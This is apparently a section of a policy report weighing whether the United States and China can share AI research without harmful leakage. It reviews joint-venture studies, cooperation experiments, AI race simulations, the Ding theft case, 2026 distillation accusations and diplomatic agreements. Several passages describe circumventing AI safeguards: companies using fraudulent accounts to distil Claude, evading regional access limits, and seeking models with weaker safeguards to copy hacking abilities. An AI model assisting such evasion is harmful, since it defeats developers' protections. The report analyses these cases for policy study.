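The resemblance between the strengths of Chinese firms and those of their foreign partners is hard to explain by the firms choosing partners similar to themselves. It also appeared among joint ventures formed before 2000, when most Chinese partners had hardly any experience of making passenger cars, and it grew as the partnerships aged. Proximity can't be the whole explanation either, because partners in different provinces also resembled each other. The Chinese firms didn't simply buy the technology, since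 only 27 of the industry's 10,626 patent transfers and licences came from a joint venture.

Bai and colleagues estimate that partnership accounted for 8.3% of the quality improvement in the Chinese partners' cars. The partners' models had 498 defects per 100 vehicles in 2001, while joint-venture models averaged 179 over the whole period. Multiplying the difference by the estimated rate of learning (0.098) gives 31 fewer defects per 100 vehicles, which is 8.3% of the total reduction of 375. The calculation assumes that firms acquired overall quality at the same rate as particular strengths.

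The estimate leaves out anything that all Chinese carmakers learned from having foreign firms in the country. *How Much Do China's Joint Venture Requirements Promote Knowledge Transfers*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, suggests that this was substantial. It puts the contribution of partnership at 3.8–19.5% and that of the mere presence of foreign carmakers at 2.8–12.7%. These figures come from a 2023 draft whose estimates the researchers later revised, but they suggest that a leader refusing a partnership while still selling in the rival's market may prevent only part of the learning.

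Workers who changed jobs seem to have carried much of the knowledge. Using the career histories of 52,898 LinkedIn users, Bai and colleagues found that 27% of workers who left a joint venture for a Chinese carmaker went to the venture's Chinese partner, compared with the 9% expected by chance. These moves could account for about a third of the learning between partners, and shared suppliers for about a seventh. The researchers warn that neither figure is causal, since firms that were already close may also have exchanged more staff.

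### Joint ventures across Chinese industry

*International Joint Ventures and Internal Technology Transfer vs. External Technology Spillovers* (Jiang, Keller and colleagues, 2018) studied joint ventures throughout Chinese manufacturing from 1998 to 2007. Foreign investors tended to choose large, productive and innovative partners, which might have done better than other firms anyway. The study therefore used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in each partner's performance after the joint venture began with the change over the same years at Chinese firms that never had one. This method removes any fixed advantage of the chosen firms. The estimates would still be biased if those firms were already improving faster, but the study found no sign of that in the seven years before the ventures began.

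Chinese firms' productivity rose by about 7% and their patent applications by about 5% after they formed joint ventures with foreign investors. The productivity estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. A second method, which allows the effect to differ between firms and years, gave an estimate of 15%. Productivity here means revenue relative to the labour and capital a firm uses, so part of the gain could reflect better prices or a better brand. The estimates were larger when the foreign investor came from the United States or Britain, which is consistent with partners learning more from firms near the technological frontier, but most countries had too few ventures for a reliable comparison.

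Firms outside the partnerships also gained. When joint ventures made up a larger share of an industry's sales, other Chinese firms in that industry were more productive, and this link strengthened after China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. By a rough calculation, these spillovers account for about 5% of the growth in average productivity over the period.

Better protection of secrets may not reduce leakage. When China joined the WTO, it dropped many joint-venture requirements and promised to protect intellectual property better, yet technology spillovers grew. Jiang and colleagues suggest that foreign investors felt safer and so brought more advanced technology. Stronger safeguards in a joint AI project might likewise persuade the leading country to share more, and some of what it shared would still spread.

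A partner may also learn less than it could. In *Joint Ventures and Technology Adoption* (2018), the economist Sabrina Howell studied how Chinese carmakers responded to fuel-economy standards introduced in 2009, which they could meet with better technology or with smaller, less powerful cars. Howell found that they generally chose less powerful cars, and that having a foreign partner did not help. A firm that profits well from its partner's models has less reason to develop its own.

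All three studies concern companies working with established products. None measured whether the foreign partner lost anything or whether the Chinese firm contributed its share, so they provide little evidence about free-riding. They do suggest that working together modestly speeds up a laggard's progress over several years. Even a modest gain could matter in AI if the leader is only a few months ahead.

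### Machines without know-how

Soviet aid to China in the 1950s offers a rare chance to separate the effects of equipment from those of knowledge. According to *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*, the Soviet Union set up over 200 industrial projects between 1953 and 1960, sent as many as 10,000 experts and educated more than 50,000 Chinese engineers.

When the Sino-Soviet alliance collapsed, some Chinese factories had received Soviet machines and training, some had received only machines, and China had to complete others alone. Michela Giorcelli and Bo Li compared these groups in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (2021). Factories that received both machines and training performed better for decades, while the benefit of machines alone soon faded. Delays and a political quarrel determined which factories missed out, so the comparison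 is less likely to be skewed by leaders choosing promising partners.

This supports the idea that a leading country can share equipment or finished products without creating a lasting competitor. But China in the 1950s had few engineers who could work out how an unfamiliar machine was made. A state that already trains large AI models could do much more with a shipment of chips.

### Rivalry and the spread of technology

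States also decide how hard to pursue foreign technology, and the balance of power may affect that decision. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tracked the spread of 20 technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, through nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each year, they also measured how concentrated the world's population, industry and military strength were in a few states.

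Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated among states. When concentration was one standard deviation lower, the average adoption rate was 5.6% a year instead of 4.26%. Milner and Solstad attribute this to governments' fear that a technologically backward country will be attacked or coerced. That fear makes them more willing to overrule the established industries that usually lobby against new technology. In Sweden, for example, worry about foreign competition helped persuade policymakers to build the first railways.

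The main analysis has 82,567 observations, but every country has the same concentration score in a given year, so the number of independent observations is much closer to the 188 years in the sample. The relationship also held when Milner and Solstad used one observation per year. Other slow changes in the world economy could still have coincided with shifts in power.

More importantly, the study measures how many telephones or miles of railway a country used, regardless of who built them, so it applies better to the spread of AI services than to the sharing of AI research. Milner and Solstad acknowledge that their theory may apply less well to cutting-edge technology, such as the machines that make computer chips, and to sensitive military systems. In those areas, a few powerful states may cooperate to keep others out. No comparable study has examined the supply side, meaning when leaders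 choose to share, according to *Trump, U.S.-China competition, and the future of technology transfer*.

### Do people mind when a partner gains?

In Grieco's formula, a state always puts some weight on the gap between its partner's gain and its own. Researchers can't easily measure this weight in governments, but they can survey voters. Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, told a representative sample of 2,350 Americans about a trade policy and varied at random who would gain or lose jobs from it.

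When the United States gained jobs, average support was almost the same whether the trading partner gained or lost them (2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale). But respondents cared a great deal about their own country. Only 22% were in favour when one American would lose a job and 1,000 people abroad would gain one.

A minority did prefer the partner to lose, though this was not visible in the average. These people favoured hierarchy between groups, or had said in a survey about two months earlier that trade helps one country's workers at the expense of the other's. The second group fits Powell's argument that concern about a partner's gain depends on circumstances, since these respondents believed they were in a contest.

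The experiment does not quite test an AI leader's fear that the laggard will gain more, because when both countries gained, respondents generally understood them to gain about equally. Sympathy for foreign workers who lost their jobs may also have offset some rivalry. Yeung and Quek (2022) examined these possibilities in a survey experiment during the US-China trade war. People wanted their own side to gain more when both sides gained, but concern for the other side offset this wish to be ahead when that side was losing.

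Relations with China had worsened since Mutz and Kim's 2013 survey, which could explain why the two results differ. Powell's model would predict such a change, but the experiments also asked different questions.

Surveys about AI itself suggest that the public wants both to cooperate with rival countries and to stay ahead of them. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe questioned 2,000 Americans in 2018 for *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*. On average, respondents weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to stay ahead of China, and that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an AI arms race. People who supported one policy were hardly less likely to support the other. However, respondents could have taken "cooperate" to mean anything from a telephone hotline to a shared laboratory, and few of them had used a capable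 AI system by then.

Voters do not decide whether to share training methods, and officials know things about a rival's intentions that voters don't. Public opinion matters more when a project needs money from a legislature, or when politicians can win support by accusing a partner of theft.

### Free-riding in the laboratory

Experimenters can study free-riding directly by setting the payoffs themselves. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (2000), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 112 students in groups of four and gave each player 20 tokens a round. Each token a player contributed to a common project returned 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

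In half of the rounds, players could also pay to reduce another player's earnings after seeing what that player had contributed. Some groups stayed together throughout and others changed members every round. The table shows the average share of their tokens that players contributed.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| New group every round | about 19% | about 58% |
| Same group throughout | about 38% | about 85% |

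Contributions stayed high or rose when players could punish free-riders, but otherwise dwindled until most players gave little or nothing. Players paid to punish free-riders even when they were unlikely to meet again, which a purely selfish person would not do. Contributions were also higher when players kept the same partners, in line with the models of repeated games.

Punishment works less well in some places. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 6 of the 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston. In some cities, players often punished those who had contributed generously, perhaps in revenge for being punished. States that distrust one another could likewise treat each penalty as an attack and retaliate.

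The players in these games also knew exactly what everyone had contributed. Kristoffel Grechenig, Andreas Nicklisch and Thöni made this information unreliable in *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (2010). Players still punished each other, often the wrong people. Once the errors were more than trivial, punishment no longer produced high contributions, and groups were worse off than if nobody could punish. A joint AI laboratory can count the researchers a state sends but can't easily tell whether they are its best, so penalties for poor contributions might do more harm than good.

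These experiments do not model leakage, because no player can use a contributed token against the person who gave it. A government might pay its dues like a generous player in Boston and still refuse to reveal a training method.

### Simulated AI races

Simulation games come closer to the actual decision because players have to choose between sharing and keeping a lead. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies, choosing research and policies over several rounds, and facilitators decide the outcomes. Players have come from government, industry and universities. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, describes what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years.

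In the simulation games, races between teams were common and destabilising. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but often struggled to sustain them, and good outcomes usually depended on cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal because teams could steal research instead of negotiating for it. These are the facilitators' impressions, so they don't provide a rate of cooperation or a reliable ranking of teams' reasons for withholding research.

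RAND's "Day After" exercises put participants in the role of senior American officials responding to a crisis caused by advanced AI. They can show which options such a group considers and what information it lacks. But all the participants play officials of the same government, so the exercises can't show whether a rival would accept an offer to cooperate or keep to an agreement.

The designers of a game also influence its results. If the first team to reach a milestone wins, players will race. A facilitator who believes that agreements prevent disasters may reward teams that sign them. Comparing versions of the same game with different prizes for being first would show how much the rules affect the results. Players also know the game will end within hours or days, so a team that breaks a promise near the end has little retaliation to fear.

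## Observed leakage of AI technology

AI technology already crosses borders without anyone agreeing to share it. For a state deciding whether to join a shared laboratory, the relevant leakage is therefore only what its rival would learn through the laboratory and would not have learned otherwise. Suppose the leading state develops a training method that its rival would pick up in eight months anyway. If the rival learns the method immediately through the laboratory, the leader loses an eight-month head start. The leader would lose far more if the rival would never have found the method, and nothing if it was about to publish the method itself.

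### Published research and open weights

Much AI knowledge crosses borders legally. American and Chinese researchers read each other's papers and sometimes write them together, and companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download. The owners choose to publish this knowledge, so it is not leakage, but it reduces what a rival could still gain from a joint project.

Open weights now flow largely from China, which trails in AI, to the United States, which leads. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that most American frontier models are closed, while China promotes cheaper open ones that have become more popular with American companies. An American laboratory can therefore study some of China's best models whether or not the two governments cooperate. A Chinese laboratory can at most query the best American models, and it often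 has to evade Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on access from China to do so.

### Theft by an insider

The best evidence of theft is the conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, in San Francisco in January 2026. A jury found him guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which means stealing them to benefit a foreign government. He took thousands of pages of confidential information about Google's AI technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In 2023 Ding founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan, that proposed to train large AI models. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors cited documents about copying and upgrading Google's computing platform for China.

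Judge Vince Chhabria overturned Ding's economic espionage convictions in August. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, and nothing at the trial suggested that Ding's colleagues in China worked for it. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

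The seven theft convictions stood. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The State Department later imposed sanctions on Ding's business network while he was appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

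The court therefore found that Ding stole the secrets, but did not find that he did so for Beijing. A theft conviction doesn't require proof that anyone used the stolen secrets, so the case doesn't show how much Chinese AI gained. The secrets concerned the supercomputers that train models. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of model weights.

The case shows how much one employee with ordinary access can copy. A joint laboratory would give such access to many more foreign researchers, so the additional leakage could be large. However, a single disorganised thief is weak evidence of how much theft occurs, because more careful thieves are harder to catch.

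### Staff who change employers

Researchers who move abroad take their know-how with them, usually without breaking any law. In 2025, Tencent appointed a former OpenAI researcher as its chief AI scientist, and ByteDance hired a senior Google researcher to lead its basic AI research. In *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the think tank MacroPolo found that 28% of the top fifth of AI researchers, judged by their papers at a leading conference, worked in China in 2022, up from 11% in 2019.

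These measurements show where people work but not what they passed on, and they include people who never left China. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek. About a quarter had belonged to an American institution at some point, and their training there may have helped DeepSeek, but more than half had studied and worked only in China.

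Bai and colleagues linked about a third of the learning between joint-venture partners in the Chinese car industry to workers who changed jobs. A joint AI laboratory would probably lead more workers to change jobs, because each side would get to know the other's best people.

### Smuggled chips

Smuggled chips increase a rival's absorptive capacity, since stolen weights and methods are useless without machines to run them on. They aren't technology leakage in the sense used here, because a chip reveals little about how to train a model.

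A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips. The total amount of smuggling is much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Joint research would not obviously add to this trade unless the partners installed restricted chips in each other's countries.

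### The dispute over distillation

Governments argue most about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have terms that restrict developing competing systems with their models' answers. A competitor that breaks these terms obtains technology for a use its owner did not agree to, so this is leakage whether or not it is a crime.

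In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's answer. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described new campaigns by seven Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
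|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
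| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

The totals are misleading because they cover different periods. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day over three months and DeepSeek about 860,000 a day over two weeks, so DeepSeek's daily rate was roughly half of Alibaba's, even though its total was only a twelfth as large.

Anthropic counted traffic on its own systems, which outsiders can't inspect. It is also an interested party, because it competes with these companies and campaigns for controls on chip exports to China. But OpenAI has made similar complaints since early 2025, and Google has published its own account of the problem.

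The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a company learned. Anthropic believes that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as its own model's, saving at least some for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean data it had already collected. But Anthropic found in its own research that developers can make significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies collected.

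If Anthropic is right, Moonshot and DeepSeek also leaked their own customers' secrets to an American company while trying to copy its model. The requests they forwarded to Anthropic included surveillance footage from a user who Anthropic thinks probably had links to the Chinese military, and live passwords for a Russian government database.

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and objected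 that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million left out the value of the data it had taken.

The advisory is an accusation by one government, and parts of it are hard to follow. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but two of the 12, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not released until August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but in that case the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had released for anyone to use.

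The agencies also inferred from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the core of these companies' work. That is evidence of how hard the companies tried, but not of how much they gained. Developers train leading models on trillions of tokens, so billions of tokens would be a small part of the data. They could still matter more than their share suggests, because developers tend to use such data late in training, when a model is learning to reason and carry out tasks.

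China's commerce ministry rejected the charge as groundless the next day. According to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the ministry argued that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones, and that Washington was trying to suppress competition. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July the ministry had accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). Distilling a Chinese model is not leakage if the company that released it agreed to this use in the model's licence.

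Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In some of these, researchers described their own use of American models, which is better evidence than an accusation. In 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used two OpenAI models to produce training material in several languages. The government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

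The people Reuters interviewed disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Their disagreement matters for joint research because it affects how much Chinese laboratories stand to learn. If these laboratories' progress comes mainly from distillation, they may know much less about training frontier models than their products suggest, and a joint project could teach them a great deal. If it comes mostly from their own engineering, they have less to learn. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without answers from American models, but only the companies could do this for their best models, and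 they have little reason to publish the result. Chinese models are still behind, but that doesn't settle the question either, because a laboratory that copied everything and an inventive one that was short of chips would both stay behind.

### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure the gap between closed and open-weight models in time. If a closed model reaches a certain score in January and an open-weight model first matches it in May, the open model is four months behind.

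Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a general index of capability, and its *Open-weight models* page covers a separate study of cybersecurity. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two Chinese open models with earlier closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests, some with public questions and others with private ones. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) cites Emberson's estimate of the gap between countries.

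| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and earlier closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months |
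| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months |
| Emberson, cited by Finke | Chinese and American models | about 7 months |

Although the best open-weight models are Chinese, open-weight models and Chinese models are different groups, so a gap measured for one may not hold for the other.

The shorter estimates of the gap may be too low, because developers can prepare a model for tests whose questions are public. That would explain why the gap is about twice as long on tests with private questions. All these estimates also leave out unreleased models, so they may understate the gap between what the leader and its rival have built.

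It is hard to say whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag in cybersecurity seems to have shrunk since. But an earlier Epoch AI estimate of the general gap was three months, slightly less than its later figure. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

### Why a short gap cuts both ways

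A leader four months ahead of its rival has less to lose from sharing research than one two years ahead, because a joint laboratory that let the rival catch up at once would erase a smaller lead. Much of what the leader with the four-month lead knows will also reach the rival soon even without sharing.

A leader with a short lead may need all of it. Suppose it has a four-month lead and wants to spend three months testing a dangerous new model before releasing it. It can do so and still be first. If sharing shortens that lead by two months, it has to cut the testing short or let its rival go first. A leader with a two-year lead could give up the same two months and still have ample time for the tests.

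In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a small lead matters most when the remaining steps in the race are clear. A leader that expects a large prize for being first may therefore guard a lead of a few months more closely as the end approaches.

Finke thinks the size of the gap could also strongly affect what states want from a restraint agreement. A leader well ahead can accept limits that lift only when the danger has passed, even if that is hard to verify. A leader with a rival close behind would have more reason to insist on terms that both sides can check.

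### Does leakage show that cooperation is unsafe?

Opponents of cooperation can argue that companies that use false names to break a contract would not respect the rules of a joint laboratory. If the American agencies are right that Beijing probably knew, its promise to police those companies would also be less credible. These are good reasons to doubt a partner's promises, but they don't establish how much more the partner would learn through a joint project, because all the leakage described here happened without one.

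Supporters of sharing can reply that withholding technology has not stopped it from spreading. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Two months later, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had made the debate about such restrictions irrelevant. Epoch AI has since found that Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

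The reply is right that withholding a capability doesn't keep it scarce for long, but wrong to treat the delay as worthless. AISI and Epoch AI both found that open models were still months behind in cybersecurity, and software companies can use those months to fix their products. Anthropic also reported in September that it had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or its successor Mythos 5, neither of which the general public could use.

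Withholding AI capabilities works less well when only one company does it. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, a publicly available model with strong safeguards, and gave up. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

An agreement's safety therefore depends mostly on what it would expose. Rivals already obtain published research and the outputs of public models, so sharing these would add little leakage. Weights and unpublished training methods seem to have stayed secret much more often. A joint project to build frontier models would put both within a rival's reach, while exchanging general descriptions of how AI systems fail would not.

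Despite the accusations, the United States and China also agreed to continue talks on AI on 20 September, twelve days after the advisory, as Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The United States proposed that the two governments warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, which they could do without sharing any research.

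## What governments have agreed to share and refused to share

If governments refuse to share AI research because they fear leakage, they should agree most readily to measures that reveal little. A government that mainly wants to stay ahead would do much the same, but it would also withhold things that reveal nothing, such as chips, if they helped its rival catch up. The talks between the United States and China since 2024 include both measures that reveal little and measures that reveal nothing but could help a rival catch up.

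### The first talks, in Geneva and Lima

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before President Joe Biden left office.

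Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An American official had publicly urged China to make this commitment six months earlier. The agreement did not require either country to reveal or give up any technology, so fear of leakage is a poor explanation for the delay. Neither country can check that the other is keeping the promise, because that would mean inspecting the other's nuclear command system.

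### Three summits in 2026

President Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two governments agreed to hold new talks on AI. According to an academic assessment from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the meeting made their dialogue on AI more pragmatic. But two months later the governments had announced few details, according to Chow (2026) in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

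Some Americans valued the talks mainly as a source of information. Chow quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, who argued that dialogue lets Americans see where Chinese AI is going, what has succeeded or failed, and where it is vulnerable. She also spoke of learning how to exploit those vulnerabilities. A Chinese official who heard this would have good reason to say little. Even when the two sides only talk, the laggard also has reason to worry about leakage.

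The incident channel came out of talks in New York on 20 September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*). Trump was less ambitious. On the day he received Xi in Washington, he wrote in a post about AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is" (The News International, 2026, *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi*).

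As that summit closed, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a list of outcomes, and the Chinese government then published its own. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. In both, the governments promise a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with a meeting in November. The American text uses Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence". The White House said both sides had agreed to use this name, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

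Berkowitz also points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. These details affect both free-riding and leakage. A state could free-ride by receiving warnings and never sending any, and its partner couldn't easily tell whether it was withholding warnings or had no incidents to report. A state that reported honestly might leak information, because a detailed account of how a model got out of control would also show what the model can do.

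In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, but neither Bessent's remarks after the meeting nor the Chinese summary mentioned such an exchange.

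Bessent announced a new promise that humans would be involved in military decisions made by AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first described it as covering "any military decisions" made by AI, and later as covering major military operations, which is much narrower. In the summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, which Xiong (2026) reproduces in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the summary doesn't mention a military promise. China may have agreed to what Bessent described, but so far the details come only from the American side.

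| Measure | Outcome by early December 2026 | What a state would have to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue between governments | Both sides agreed | Only what its officials choose to say |
| Incident channel | Both sides agreed, without defining an incident | That something went wrong, and perhaps how |
| Human involvement in major military action | Both sides agreed, according to Bessent | Nothing, unless the other side can check |
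| Exchange of testing practices | The United States expects it | Test methods, and perhaps what its models can do |
| Looser chip controls | The United States kept them out of the September AI talks | Very little about its research |
| Joint work on frontier models | Neither side has announced a proposal | Training methods and perhaps weights |

Most of this fits the leakage explanation, though chips don't. The two governments agreed to measures that reveal little, have yet to confirm one that would reveal more, and have not publicly considered the one that would reveal the most.

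### Chip controls before Shenzhen

US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said in New York that export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks, according to Caixin's report *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026). Two months later, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls. It filed the new rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, and the rule took effect on 19 November, the day he met Xi.

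Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to use them remotely by renting computing power from data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its rule would stop companies from using such arrangements to get around the existing restrictions.

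According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the agency's measure of a chip's capacity. About 760 Nvidia H200s, the most advanced chips that China may buy under licence, would reach it. The rule therefore also affects projects much smaller than training a frontier model.

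A user learns little about how to train a model by renting a chip, so the controls make more sense as an attempt to keep a lead than to prevent leakage. But a government that thinks it cannot stop leaks might also restrict chips so that its rival can make less use of what leaks.

The same November rule formally deleted an export classification for the weights of certain AI models, a control aimed directly at leakage. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the regulation containing it. These decisions are hard to explain if officials' main worry was that weights would reach China. They may have thought that companies were already guarding their weights well enough, or that other legal powers would suffice if needed.

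### The reasons each side gives

American officials have mostly talked about staying ahead of China. In June, Bessent said the "biggest risk" of AI was China overtaking the United States, which he ranked above safety and job losses (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, and he told reporters he was reluctant to add guardrails for a similar reason.

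These arguments are about the advantage of being first. Officials complain about leakage, most forcefully in September's accusations of distillation, but they have not publicly cited it as the reason for limiting the dialogue. Trump's argument is also incomplete, because although slowing down alone would help China catch up, a slowdown that both countries observed might leave the American lead intact. His argument applies to a joint slowdown only if he expects China to cheat, which would be free-riding on American restraint.

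After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that the promise on military AI had nothing to do with competition. The promise may have been possible because neither country moves ahead in developing AI if both keep humans involved in launching major operations. Bessent's explanation of China's behaviour in June was that China is willing to talk only because the United States is ahead. If he is right, sharing research that removed the lead would also remove China's reason to negotiate.

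Chinese officials say all countries can gain from AI. Seth quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying in May that the two countries should work together to develop and govern AI for the common welfare. In September the Chinese government called the new dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and opposes the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains.

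Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with headquarters provisionally in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal emphasises common rules and help for developing countries, but it doesn't commit China to revealing its companies' training methods, so it doesn't show whether China would share what it most wants to protect. *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (Stan, 2026) describes how Xi again urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI the day before he met Trump in Shenzhen.

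Openness also suits a country that is behind, as Camacho and colleagues' model suggests. China's conduct is therefore more informative where it has something to lose, and there it is mixed. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models. But the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they would disclose confidential information.

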